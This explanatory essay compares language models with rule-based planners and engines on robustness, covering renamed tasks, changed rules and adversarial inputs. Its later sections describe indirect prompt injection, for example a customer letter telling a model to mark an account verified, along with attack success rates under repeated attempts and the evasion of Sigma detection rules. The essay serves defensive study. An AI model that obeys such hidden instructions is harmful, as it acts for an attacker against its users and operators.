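A language model predicts tokens, and familiar names make this easier. For example, in most texts where somebody drives a truck from Paris to London, the truck is in London afterwards. Replacing the names with random strings removes this help. The model could still apply the preconditions and effects as written, but its design does not guarantee that it will. Renaming is a covariate shift because it changes the inputs while the correct plan stays the same apart from its names.

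### The failures of 2022 to 2024

Early language models did very badly on renamed tasks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 tasks from Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacked blocks one at a time. Each task had only three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks, but no ordinary language model reached 5% on a renamed version called Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back.

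OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the tasks with normal names, 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld and 37.3% with random strings. In a delivery domain, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop, from 94% to 52%. The symbolic planner Fast Downward solved all 600 Blocksworld tasks under every set of names, in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took nearly two minutes per task with random strings.

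Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 tasks with impossible goals. It correctly identified 27 as impossible, and for 54 it produced a full plan that could not work. A symbolic planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state without finding the goal, although on a large task it may run out of time first.

GPT-4 had trouble even keeping track of where blocks were. Zhao and Macbeth (2025) gave it dialogues from SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 that moved objects in a simulated world of blocks in response to typed commands. They then asked it simple questions about where the objects had ended up. GPT-4 did well on basic cases, but its accuracy fell to as low as 16% in some conditions with longer dialogues. SHRDLU stored every object's position explicitly, so a long dialogue did not make its record less reliable.

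Zhao and Macbeth conclude that GPT-4 "appears to be no match for SHRDLU". That is fair for these dialogues, but the dialogues came from the small world and vocabulary that SHRDLU's author had programmed, and GPT-4 had no special preparation for them. The study shows the value of an explicit record of the state. It doesn't show that SHRDLU was robust outside its own world, and its results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, may not apply to newer models.

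### Frontier models against the best planners

Most of these findings no longer hold for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were far harder than the earlier ones. Some had hundreds of blocks, and some of the planners' solutions had more than 1,000 steps.

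Each language model received the formal description of the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. A separate program checked every plan step by step. The three symbolic planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

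| System | Tasks solved, normal names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, solved more tasks than any planner. After renaming, it solved 6% fewer tasks, while GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer.

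The totals hide large differences between domains. The next table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with whichever of the three planners did best in each domain, out of 45 tasks:

| Domain | Best planner | Gemini, normal names | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
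| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 34 | 16 | 15 |

Gemini did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. The planners did clearly better in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, regardless of how the symbols were named. Choosing the best planner for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. Using Gemini for the first four domains in the table and planners for the rest would have solved 282 with normal names.

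Small gaps in these tables mean little, because each model had only one attempt at each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming than before it, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks. Random strings are very unlikely to have made the tasks easier, so some of these gains must be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with normal names and three fewer with random ones, and both results are best read as draws.

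Gemini may also have recognised some domains despite the renamed symbols. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by noticing that a task about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. It could then draw on strategies from its training data for those domains. It never identified the other four.

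After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 104 to 97 solved tasks in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not, a loss of seven in each group. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the unrecognised domains. This is strong evidence against the view in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) that drops after renaming confirm that progress in planning "rests on world-knowledge exploitation rather than symbolic search". That description fits GPT-4.1, which solved no tasks without familiar names, much better than it fits Gemini.

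The planners still need far less computing power. They run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds if they solve a task at all, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning for renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so part of its robustness came from extra computation. The planners had 30 minutes per task and might have solved more with longer. In a 2026 talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* at ICAPS, the main academic conference on planning, Seipp argued that a language model is still rarely the best choice of planner, and that having it build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper.

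A planner that cannot solve a task runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks valid. Corrêa and colleagues needed the checking program to tell invalid plans from valid ones, and a user without such a program would receive both.

Among smaller models, size and longer reasoning may improve some parts of planning but not others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes. They barely improved answers about which states or actions are reachable, which depend on many possible sequences of actions. A symbolic planner handles both kinds of question by search. It is unclear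 whether frontier models show the same split, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found plans of hundreds of steps and could hardly have done so without some way of choosing among sequences.

### Partial renaming and misleading names

Two studies from late 2026 examined renaming more closely, although with models from 2025 or earlier. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced a growing share of the action and fact names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 tasks with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. With only 40 tasks, the small differences between steps are unreliable, but the overall fall is substantial. The model produced more malformed plans and impossible actions as names were replaced, and it never declined to answer.

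Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the worst possible names. They trained a small language model to invent them, and rewarded it when another model's plan failed and when the new names had little to do with the old ones. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed task was still solvable. The table shows the share of tasks solved by two reasoning models that answered in one go:

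| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Names from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlocking a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Going to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Going to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

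These tasks are simple, and random words did limited damage in several of them. The trained model's names did much more harm, even though the model had been trained against a different target, DeepSeek-V3.2. Asking an untrained model for deceptive names worked less well, and o4-mini solved more door and Blocksworld tasks with those names than with random words.

When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the vocabulary of the object task back into ordinary words, it recovered most of the meanings and then planned well with its own translation. It apparently had trouble interpreting strange names while planning. Letting it act one step at a time and observe each result also raised its score on the door task from 14% to 53%.

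A company's database might well contain meaningless codes, but nobody chooses those codes to defeat a language model. Tests with random words or strings are therefore a better guide to how a model will perform in ordinary use, while tests with the trained names are a better guide to what an attacker could do by controlling the vocabulary.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Similar tests exist for school mathematics. GSM-Symbolic took 100 word problems from the older GSM8K benchmark and produced 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. It tested 25 models, found that accuracy consistently fell on the variants, and suggested that language models cannot reason logically. In a harder version, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

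The evidence for the basic effect now looks much weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models, all with open weights. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 85% will usually score between 78% and 92% by chance alone. The 50 variants of one problem also share its difficulty, so they do not count as 50 independent questions. After allowing for both, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in only eight of the 20 models.

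The reanalysis also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, contrary to what the benchmark's creators had reported. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to harder arithmetic rather than the new wording. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The reanalysis did not cover the versions with added clauses or the four OpenAI models in the original study.

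Stronger models have reduced the problem further. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven families of changes to the same 100 problems, each at increasing intensity. The stronger models largely handled changes in format and wording, but did much worse on questions they should not have answered, especially ones with an impossible premise. This serious weakness is different from the failure to handle new names that GSM-Symbolic made famous.

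*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that one method in which a model writes a short program for each problem and a computer runs it was less robust on GSM-Symbolic than ordinary step-by-step text. The model could already do the arithmetic, so running code added little. If the model misread the problem while translating it into code, the computer ran the wrong calculation.

### When the rules themselves change

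Suppose a new rule requires trucks to have a permit to drive between Paris and London. The names stay the same, but the old "drive" action is now missing a precondition. A symbolic planner with the old description will keep producing plans in which trucks without permits cross the border, and a program that checks plans against the same description will approve them. The plans are guaranteed to be valid only under that description, which no longer matches the world.

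Adding the permit to the preconditions takes one line, and the planner then applies it to every truck. A dispatcher could paste the new regulation into a language model's prompt just as quickly, but the model may fall back on familiar patterns from its training data instead of following the new rule. If nobody tells either system about the permit, both will get the plan wrong.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small programming language. Each prompt contained a program and the formal rules for running it, and the model had to give the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that "+" meant subtraction (5 + 3 is 2) and "<" meant "greater than". In another, the operators kept their usual meanings but were written with unfamiliar symbols from the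 ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

These are some of the results on 162 short programs written by people, with the rules in a notation that breaks execution into very small steps:

| Model | Standard operators | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
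| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |

Except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models did much better with a symbol they had rarely seen than with a familiar symbol that had a new meaning. Most models could match individual rules with descriptions in words almost perfectly, so misreading the notation can't explain this gap. They could identify the rule that turned "+" into subtraction but often did not apply it throughout a program. Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. With it, Llama 3.3 70B scored 77% under standard rules and 2% under swapped ones.

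The notation used for the rules also mattered. QwQ 32B scored only 7% on swapped operators in the table, but 71% when the same rules were written in a coarser notation. A developer who tested only one notation could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores show that language models can follow rules that contradict their training, but this ability was less reliable in longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines, Gemini scored 69% with standard operators, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with swapped operators. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 23% and 17%, respectively. The unfamiliar symbols roughly doubled the number of tokens in these programs, which may have contributed to the errors.

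Rule-based interpreters supplied the correct answers for all of these tests only because the researchers had edited the interpreters' rules. With the old rules, an interpreter would have computed 5 + 3 as 8 every time. The fair comparison is therefore between a rule system with edited rules and a language model with a changed prompt. An edit always takes effect where the rule applies, whereas a new instruction in a prompt may work almost always, as with Gemini on short programs, or almost never.

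A related problem arises when an input has already broken a rule. For example, a formal language might require equal numbers of a's and b's, with every a before every b. A string that starts with "ba" breaks the rule about order, but it can still satisfy the rule about equal numbers. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* studies how several neural network designs, including the Transformer used in most large language models, continue such prompts. A strict grammar checker would reject the string. Rejection is the better response to a damaged payment file, but a system should still answer a customer's ungrammatical complaint based on the rest of its meaning.

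### Applying many written rules with exceptions

Most written rules are less orderly than those of a programming language. A shop might refund items returned within seven days, refuse refunds for opened items, and make an exception for defective ones. A customer who returns an opened, defective kettle on the third day should get a refund, but working that out requires considering all three rules together.

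*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 96 invented situations. It extracted 200 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and books, then complicated them with conditions, exceptions, conflicts and priorities. Each prompt contained 200 rules, of which five were relevant. The models had to find those five, apply them in the right order and answer a question about the situation.

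GPT-5.5 had the best score, 54 out of 100, when the five rules came from the same kind of document. When they came from different kinds, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 50. GPT-5.5 found 69% of the relevant rules in the first setting and 52% in the second. Rules with exceptions were the hardest to apply correctly. The average score also fell as chains of rules got longer, from 68 for two steps to 31 for four.

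Models also made mistakes after finding the right rules. Of the answers that cited all five relevant rules, 66% misapplied at least one cited rule, and 75% had problems combining the intermediate conclusions. Removing the 195 irrelevant rules from the prompt raised MiniMax-M2.7's score only from about 25 to 41.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes where possible and set Gemini's to low, even though the questions required several steps. Another language model wrote the situations and the reference answers, and a third graded the responses. Its grades correlated fairly well with those of human graders (about 0.76 to 0.84), but the humans agreed with each other more closely. The scoring also gave points for citing rules and explaining each step, so a score of 54 does not mean the model reached the right conclusion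 in 54% of cases.

*RuleWeaver* did not include a rule-based system. An engine given all 200 rules in formal notation would not overlook one because of the 195 others. But someone would first have to formalise the rules, resolve conflicts between them and extract the facts from each story, including whether the kettle counts as "defective". The benchmark tests both this interpretation and the application of the rules, whereas an engine only applies them.

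Language models seem to be good at that kind of interpretation. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) compared models with people on everyday rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a naughty pet monkey does the opposite. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judged whether someone had broken the rule.

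Both the people and the models gave weight to wording and purpose. Half of the participants saw published examples, and the other half saw new ones that the researchers wrote after the models' training cut-offs. The models' judgements closely matched the people's on the new examples too, so memory of the published ones can't explain the match. The people relied slightly less on the wording in the new examples, for reasons the researchers had not expected, and so did all four models.

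An engine with only the rule "no dogs" would turn away the guide dog and admit the monkey. A language model can often handle such a case without a new rule, because it considers the rule's purpose. This flexibility is a drawback when people want the exact wording to decide. A model that considers the purpose of the bank's £500 limit might hold a suspicious payment of £499, which the customer could not have predicted from the written rules.

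## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses to make a system fail. For example, a £499 purchase abroad is usually legitimate, but a fraudster who learns that the bank's rules ignore purchases of £500 or less can spend £499 repeatedly. Adversarial inputs create a distribution shift as other changes do, but the person choosing them can study the system first and then concentrate on its weakest point.

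### Worst-case risk

Error rates usually average over whatever cases happen to arrive. When an adversary chooses the inputs, the relevant quantity is the worst-case risk:

R(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], where x′ ranges over A(x)

Here f is the system, and (x, y) is an input with its correct output, drawn from P, the conditions developers built the system for. A(x) is the set of versions of x that the adversary could submit, including x itself, and x′ is one of those versions. The loss ℓ(f(x′), y) measures how bad the system's output for x′ is when the right answer is y. The maximum is the highest loss over all versions in A(x), and E averages it over the cases in P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the share of cases in which at least one version in A(x) produces an error.

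*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this formula in which A(x) contains every input within a small distance ε of x. That suits photographs, where ε can limit how much each pixel changes. In text, adding "not" can reverse the meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so researchers have to define the allowed changes another way, for example with a list of synonyms. Enlarging A(x) can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it, so a worst-case figure means little without a description of the set.

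For natural shifts, Wang and colleagues average the loss over a range of possible distributions. A low average loss does not usefully limit the worst-case loss. Suppose a scammer can word each message in m ways, all equally common among ordinary scams, and a filter misses a share r of these messages. The worst-case risk is the share of scams with at least one wording that gets through. It is at most m × r, because the filter misses at least 1/m of the wordings of each such scam. If twenty words in a message each have one synonym, m is 2²⁰, or about a million. A filter that misses only one message in a million could then miss every scam, if each scammer finds the one wording that works.

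### Does natural robustness predict adversarial robustness?

Accuracy on familiar data tends to go with accuracy on shifted data, but robustness to adversarial inputs seems only weakly linked to robustness to natural shifts, at least in image models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compared effective robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, with effective robustness to natural shifts. Eight correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. The two highest involved ordinary image corruptions, and no correlation for adversarial attacks exceeded 0.36.

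*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) helps explain this result. Making an image classifier more resistant to the worst small change provably makes it more resistant to random noise too. But most natural shifts don't fit the mathematical definition of a "small change". A photograph of a cow on a beach differs from one of a cow in a field in almost every pixel, so a guarantee about tiny changes to the second photograph doesn't apply to the first. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that training against adversarial changes can reduce natural robustness, because it affects how much a model relies on misleading cues such as backgrounds.

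The results for language models are just as mixed. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, took methods designed to improve either adversarial or out-of-distribution robustness and measured their effect on both. The correlation between the two was neutral for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, negative for the 13-billion version and positive for Mixtral, another open model. The study covers too few models, all of them old, to establish what determines whether the correlation is positive or negative. It suggests that a developer can't assume that work on one type of robustness will help with the other.

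In the 2023 ChatGPT study, ChatGPT and DeBERTa, a much smaller neural network, had the same F1 score (60.6) at judging the sentiment of product reviews too recent for ChatGPT's training data. On 148 other sentences, altered to mislead a sentiment classifier, the attack success rate was 40% against ChatGPT and 67% against DeBERTa, compared with 50% for random guessing. The reviews and the altered sentences came from different sources, so the comparison isn't exact, but someone who had seen only the review scores would have expected no difference between the models.

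In that study, ChatGPT did better than all nine other models on each of the six adversarial classification tests, but attacks still succeeded against it 18% to 55% of the time. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a chatbot from early 2023 tested on a fixed set of altered sentences. The main concern today is an attacker who can keep trying against a model that can take actions.

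### Evading hand-written rules

An attacker can influence a rule-based system only through the features that its rules test, so the bank's fraudster gains nothing by rewording the description of a purchase. Until somebody changes the rules, the same attempt will always get the same result, and anyone who learns of one that works can reuse it. If the rules are public, an attacker can search for gaps on a private copy without setting off any alarms.

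Companies face this problem when they monitor their networks. They collect records of events, such as a program starting on an employee's computer, and scan them with rules that security experts have written to recognise known attacks. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, tested 292 rules from Sigma, a widely used public collection. For each rule, they used a Windows computer to carry out the malicious action it describes and confirmed that the rule matched. They then looked for another way to write the command that had exactly the same effect without matching the rule or setting off any additional one.

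| Result | Rules (of 292) |
|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 (38%) |
| Partly evaded | 19 (7%) |
| Evasion seemed possible, but not confirmed | 51 (17%) |
| Rule was faulty and did not detect what its author intended | 12 (4%) |

The team neither found nor suspected an evasion for the remaining 100 or so rules, roughly a third of the total. For each rule it could evade, the team wrote at least three evasions, which needed only simple changes.

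The 38% is a share of rules, and the share of attacks that would go unnoticed could be quite different. An intruder usually has to take several steps, and a rule for a later step may catch what an earlier rule missed. The rules also date from February 2021 and cover only one type of event, though it was the most common in the collection. On the other hand, Uetz and colleagues lacked the software or the time to fully examine some rules, so a determined attacker might evade more of them.

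Fixing each evasion as it turns up has limited value. Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to make the affected rules detect every variation. Someone who writes a rule in response to one attack can't foresee all of its variants, and a rule that covered them all could be too complex to run. A program that checks rules for gaps, like the one for ONCOCIN, wouldn't find these evasions because it combines only the conditions that the rules already mention. An intruder who doesn't know the rules may also evade them by accident, by writing a command in a way that they don't cover.

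The team addressed this by adding a learned classifier that compares each event with the rules and with harmless events the company has recorded. It flags events that resemble a rule more than they resemble ordinary activity. The team tested it on its 512 evasions and four weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users. The classifier caught 70% of the evasions with no false alerts, even though harmless events were about 145,000 times as common as malicious ones. It runs alongside the rules, so the company keeps all the detections it already had.

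The rules caught none of these inputs and the classifier caught 70%, but the comparison is biased towards the classifier because the team wrote the evasions to beat the rules and nobody tried to beat the classifier. An attacker who knew about the classifier would look for commands that resemble the company's harmless events. This would be harder than testing commands against public rules, because those events are private, but the classifier's detection rate could still fall below 70%.

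### Instructions hidden in data

A language model accepts any text, so an adversary has far more inputs to choose from. The text can also change the model's task, which an amount or a country code can't do to a rule engine. If the bank uses a language model to summarise letters from customers, a letter could contain a sentence addressed to the model, such as a request to mark the sender's account as verified. This is called prompt injection. It is direct if the user types the instruction, and indirect if an attacker hides it in an email, web page or file that the model reads for someone else.

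The attack is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the customer's letter all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers train the model to follow instructions and to give some sources priority over others, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat the letter purely as data. Database programmers had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A rule engine normally keeps the two apart as well, so nothing a customer enters as a purchase amount can add or remove a rule unless the programmers have made a mistake.

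The consequences are more serious when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending emails or running code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. The same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can affect every vulnerable agent that summarises it. A successful injection can therefore spread the same way as a successful evasion of public rules.

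A language model can also give different answers to the same input. Developers usually have it sample each token from the probabilities it assigns, so the same attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. This makes any single evasion less dependable for the attacker than a gap in a rule set, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the system is safe from that attack.

### The effect of repeated attempts

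If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in 100. For an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can easily send hundreds of messages with software, the 63% matters more than the 1%.

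Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of all tasks and never in the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Whenever tasks differ like this, the formula overestimates the chance of at least one success. It can also underestimate that chance if the attacker learns from each failure and later attempts improve.

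Measured rates mostly show the first effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If those attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would have been practically certain to succeed.

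Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may also contain thousands of near-copies of the same attack. A tester who counts them all will overestimate how much of A(x) the test has explored. Training on such a collection may not help, and in the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

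An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. It also matters whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios, where a scenario is one task with one harmful aim. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, 9% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%).

### Prompt injection rates in 2026

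The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains some of the most detailed figures. The first set comes from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, whose partners included AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In each of its 37 scenarios, an attacker tries to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or transfer money. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked against several models.

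| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection but with its standard filters for dangerous requests. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's score is imprecise because it is based on five successes in about 7,100 runs, but the gap between 1% and 24% is far too large to be chance.

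These attacks were fixed in advance, and the results depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts on an earlier edition. Its rate was 4.8% on the newer edition, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give developers a false sense of security.

The card therefore also includes tests in which the attacker was a program that improves by trial and error on the test scenarios themselves. Another test, for web browsing, used attacks that had worked against an older Claude model. In the table, each cell gives the share of successful attempts, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success:

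| Claude Fable 5.1's task | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

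In the coding tests, the safeguards were detectors that inspect incoming content before the model acts on it. They cut the share of successful attempts by about 78% against each attacker. But the stronger attacker had 200 attempts, and the detectors only reduced the number of scenarios in which it succeeded from 38 to 36. A safeguard that stops most attempts helps much less against an attacker who can keep trying. In the browsing test, Anthropic added a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded.

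Changing the attacker affected the results more than changing the model did. In the coding tests, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the earlier attacker to 90.93% with the stronger one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5 also looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less robust against the stronger one. A low rate may therefore show only that the attacker was weak, although a high rate is clear evidence of a weakness in the system.

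The rates for Fable 5.1 also include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags a request. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, so every success was against Opus 4.8. This may partly be because Gray Swan trains its attackers against earlier Claude models and doesn't adapt them to the new one. The filter may also have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. For a customer, the relevant rate is the one for the whole product, since an attacker can exploit whichever model responds.

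Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task, and someone may notice 200 attempts. This is a reasonable argument against treating 57% as a forecast, but it is weaker when attackers can rehearse on a copy of a publicly available product, as intruders can with public detection rules.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's published per-attempt attack success rates from August 2026. Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the version of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attackers and tasks, so their results do not establish that GPT-5.6 was more robust than Fable 5.1 at coding or less robust at using a computer.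 Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Safeguards and newer models have reduced attack success rates. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate without safeguards was 50.7%. Still, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the results with the stronger coding attacker do not contradict this.

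None of these rates is comparable with the 38% of detection rules that Uetz and colleagues fully evaded. They counted a rule as evaded if experts could find any way around it, while most of the rates for language models count single attempts. The number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts is a closer match, but the tasks are completely different. A fair comparison would give a rule-based filter and a language model the same messages or commands, and let an attacker adapt to each. The closest test here, the one with 512 evasions, used a learned classifier that was not a language model. A language model doing the same job might recognise a familiar command written in an unusual way. But the intruder's text could also contain instructions, which a language model might obey and a pattern-matching rule could not.

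### Certified guarantees

Every rate above comes from attacks that somebody tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The remark concerns OpenAI's tests of the model's alignment, but it applies equally to attacks. A certified guarantee is stronger because it is a proof that no input in a specified set can make the system fail.

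Such proofs are easy for simple rules. The bank's second rule applies to purchases over £500, so if an £800 purchase in an unexpected location is suspicious, it stays suspicious when the amount is reduced by less than £300.

But these proofs only establish what the rules will output, and that output can still be wrong. The fraudster who spends £499 doesn't violate the guarantee, because it doesn't cover that amount. Similarly, a proof that a Sigma rule flags every command matching its pattern would be consistent with all 512 evasions.

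Checking every allowed change to a language model's input is usually impossible, since twenty words with one synonym each already give about a million versions. One alternative is randomised smoothing, which replaces a single answer with a vote. To classify a 100-word message as a scam or not, for example, a program makes many copies of the message, keeps ten randomly chosen words in each and blanks out the rest. The model classifies every copy, and the majority decides.

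If an attacker replaces r words, only the copies that contain at least one of those words can change their vote. With r = 3, the share of copies that contain none of them is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727,

so at most 27.3% of the votes can change. If more than 77.3% of the copies originally voted "scam", the majority will still be "scam" after any replacement of any three words, however clever. The program estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so in practice the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

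| Words replaced | Votes that can change, at most | Share of "scam" votes needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 91.6% |
| 6 | 47.8% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 53.3% | No guarantee possible |

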